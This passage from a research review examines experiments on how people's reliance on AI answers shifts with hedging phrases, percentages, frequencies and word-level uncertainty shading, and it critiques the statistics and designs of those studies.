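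| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase. With so few, the 52% for "pretty sure" has a margin of error of about 20 points. The order of neighbouring phrases is therefore unreliable, but the difference between the ends of the table is large enough to trust.

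These percentages don't measure the probabilities people infer from the phrases, because reliance also depends on the stakes. In a later version of the task, a trivia game, players see a question and the opening phrase of an AI's answer, but not the answer itself. They can rely on the answer, winning points if it is right and losing points if it is wrong, or look it up later for no points. If a win and a loss are worth the same, relying gains points on average whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so a player who takes "I'm not sure" to mean 40% and one who takes it to mean 10% will both look it up. In a game with a heavy penalty for errors, players would rely on "I'm pretty sure" much less often, even if they understood it the same way.

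Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used this game in *REL-A.I* to test what else changes how much people rely on the same hedge. They ran three experiments with 50 people each.

In one experiment, people played with two agents on the same 30 geography questions. Both agents used the same moderate phrases, such as "I think it's" and "I'm pretty sure it's", but one mixed them with very confident phrases and the other with doubtful ones. People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time from the confident agent and 57.4% from the doubtful one. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, the same gap.) "I'm pretty sure" sounds doubtful from a speaker who usually says "I'm certain". The effect was strongest for "I'm pretty sure it's", at about 20%.

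The published significance test for this result treats 2,000 resampled averages as separate observations, so it greatly overstates how certain a result from 50 people can be. The direction of the result still agrees with psycholinguistic work, cited by Zhou and colleagues, in which listeners quickly adapted to how a speaker used such words. If the result holds, a phrase map can't give "pretty sure" a fixed value for readers, because the value depends on which other phrases the model uses and how often. Training a model to say "certain" less often would then also make readers rely more on "pretty sure".

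The subject matters as well. In another experiment, five agents answered questions on different subjects with the same mix of phrases.

| Subject | Confident phrases | Moderate phrases | Doubtful phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1% | 58.5% | 14.6% |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0% | 59.8% | 12.0% |
| Philosophy | 89.1% | 52.7% | 6.2% |
| World religions | 83.9% | 51.0% | 6.8% |
| Law | 83.3% | 49.6% | 7.3% |

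People relied more on moderate and doubtful phrases in the two mathematical subjects. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as calculators. People could also see each question before choosing, and may have found the mathematical ones harder to judge for themselves.

The remaining experiment added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of an agent's replies. The agent seemed much warmer and somewhat more competent, but reliance rose by an average of only 1.68 points, far less than it changed with the wording of the hedge. The abstract's claim that people rely 30% more on models they see as competent comes from comparing participants who thought better of the agent afterward with those who thought worse of it. Both their opinion and their reliance may have had the same cause.

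All these results concern only reliance. Players never saw the answers, so only the phrases could help them favour the right ones, and the researchers chose the phrases to test reactions, not to mark errors. None of the three experiments included percentages.

### Relying more on the right answers

The clearest test of selective reliance on hedges is *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). It uses recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI, GPT-4.1, which of 24 pieces to place where. Only the person sees the finished pattern, and only the AI sees the pieces. An instruction such as "the pink piece" often fits several pieces, and the AI tends to pick one and report success in the same words.

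In the experiment, 210 people in the UK read these exchanges from the instructor's side. Each participant saw one of five versions. After each placement, they rated how likely the piece was to be right and how confident the AI sounded, then chose to accept it, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The AI was right in about 36% of the cases. The last column is calculated from the other figures and counts a decision as good if the person accepted a right piece or did not accept a wrong one.

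| What participants saw | Accepted right pieces | Accepted wrong pieces | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% |
| Message plus an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong pieces only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| Description, plus hedges when the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% |

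With the original message, people accepted wrong pieces as readily as right ones. The description alone made them a good deal more selective, because they could compare it with what they had asked for. They still rated the AI's confidence at about 86 out of 100.

Hedges on wrong pieces made people even more selective about what they relied on, and brought their decisions close to those of people who could see the board. The researchers could add these hedges only because they knew which pieces were wrong, and they marked about half of them. On the marked pieces, acceptance fell from 59% to 34%. A working system lacks this information, so the result is an upper limit on what such hedges can do.

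For the fourth version, the researchers added the same hedge whenever GPT-4.1's estimates were spread widely enough over the pieces. This marked 29 wrong pieces and 13 right ones. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the wrong pieces and from 87% to 49% for the right ones. People heeded the hedge whether or not the piece was right, but the model's estimates were no better than chance at separating right pieces from wrong ones on the turns used in the study (AUROC 0.50).

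The results support only the claim that the model's hedges did no good, which is milder than the abstract's conclusion that such a hedge "can do more harm than good". None of the differences between this version and the description without hedges was statistically significant. Because 64% of the pieces were wrong, someone who never accepted anything would have made good decisions 64% of the time, and even the perfectly placed hedges did only slightly better than that. The test is still useful, since most real assistants are right more often, and rejecting everything they suggest would be a much worse strategy. Participants also judged recordings, so their mistakes did not affect anyone's puzzle.

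Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested hedges on medical questions. Their 404 participants answered with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine. Some saw answers hedged in the first person, as in the title, and others saw impersonal hedges. The first-person hedge made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. The impersonal hedge had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A phrase map would give both kinds of hedge much the same value.

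Later papers describe the effect on decisions differently. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that the first-person hedge reduced reliance when the model was wrong, while Poelitz and colleagues say that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. The original paper's abstract supports Villavicencio, Pan and Wang's account. It reports that people answered more accurately with the first-person hedge and, based on an exploratory analysis, attributes the gain to less reliance on wrong answers. Because that analysis was exploratory, it is weaker evidence of selective reliance than a planned test would give.

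Among these experiments, only the puzzle study and the first-person condition in Kim and colleagues' study show hedges making reliance more selective. In the puzzle study, someone who knew the answers placed the hedges. The reworded explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study improved how well people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, but that does not show that people acted differently.

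### Percentages and frequencies

There is less evidence on selective reliance for numbers. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested three ways of presenting a number on 50 people, using an image classifier instead of a chatbot. Participants judged whether each of 15 photographs of skin marks showed cancer, then saw the classifier's verdict and could change their answers. The classifier was right on 12. Depending on their group, participants saw no confidence figure, the classifier's raw percentage, a percentage corrected to match its accuracy, or the corrected figure as a frequency.

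People were right 53% of the time on their own and 67% after seeing the classifier's verdicts, still below the classifier's 80%. When they disagreed with the classifier, only the group shown frequencies was more likely to switch when the classifier's confidence was higher. The two groups shown percentages switched about as often at low confidence as at high. Cao and colleagues conclude that frequencies help people adjust their reliance on the classifier.

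The frequency text did not simply restate the percentage, however. For a confidence of 72%, people read that out of 100 similar images, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would really be benign. A calibrated classifier that is 72% sure an image is benign would call all 100 such images benign and be right about 72 of them. The researchers instead squared the confidence, so a rise from 60% to 95% becomes a rise from 36 to 90 in the number of images described as really benign. This exaggeration may be why people noticed the differences, and "right in 72 out of 100 similar cases" might have worked no better than "72%".

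Following the classifier's confidence didn't protect people from its mistakes either. When the classifier was wrong and had contradicted them, people switched to its answer in 8 of 18 cases with no confidence shown, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage, 14 of 23 with the corrected percentage and 12 of 21 with the frequency. These differences could be due to chance. In one case, the classifier called a melanoma benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of the participants had recognised it as cancer. Someone who paid close attention to that number would have been more likely to give up a correct answer.

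The study had about a dozen people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. But it shows that percentages, like the hedges in the puzzle game, help only if they are well targeted. If they are high where they should be low, they can't help users choose which answers to rely on, however users read them.

### One cue for the whole answer, or one for each part

One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed suggested that a chatbot could put the parts it was less sure of in bold and ask the user to check those. Villavicencio and colleagues tested something close to this. Their 192 participants, all with at least an undergraduate degree and none in medical jobs, answered eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong. They could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty, and each of the others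 saw it at a different level:

- **The whole answer.** A bar showed one uncertainty score, based on a percentage the model had stated.
- **Relations between claims.** A diagram split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- **Single words.** Red shading showed how improbable the model had found each word, and people could look up the exact figure.

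The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with the model's, and how often they were right.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Relations between claims | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

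None of the cues significantly improved people's accuracy or significantly changed how much more often they agreed with right answers than with wrong ones. Even without a cue, people agreed with right answers far more often, probably because they could check them.

Shading single words raised how often people agreed with the model's answers overall from 67.4% to 73.0%, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. This may be because people took the unshaded words to be reliable. That would be risky, because a model can write a false sentence entirely in probable words. Some participants liked the shading as a guide to what to check, and others did not.

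The diagram of claims didn't raise agreement, but it led people to check less. They clicked on links in 31.8% of trials, compared with 55.7% without any cue, and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside help. People's accuracy didn't improve, so the diagram was at best a substitute for checking. Both the diagram and the single bar also made people less sure of their own answers.

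Besides differing in detail, the levels used different sources of uncertainty and different displays. The researchers defend this as realistic because developers would use different methods for each level. But the design makes it impossible to tell whether the shading raised agreement because it was attached to words, was red, or came from token probabilities. The researchers also chose the answers without regard to how good the uncertainty estimates were, and these estimates often stay overconfident when the answer is wrong.

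This experiment used only numbers and graphics as cues. Like red shading, a hedge can mark a single claim in a paragraph, but it is much easier to overlook, and people would read it as part of the claim. The experiment can't show whether such a hedge would lead them to check that claim or only make them agree less with the whole answer.
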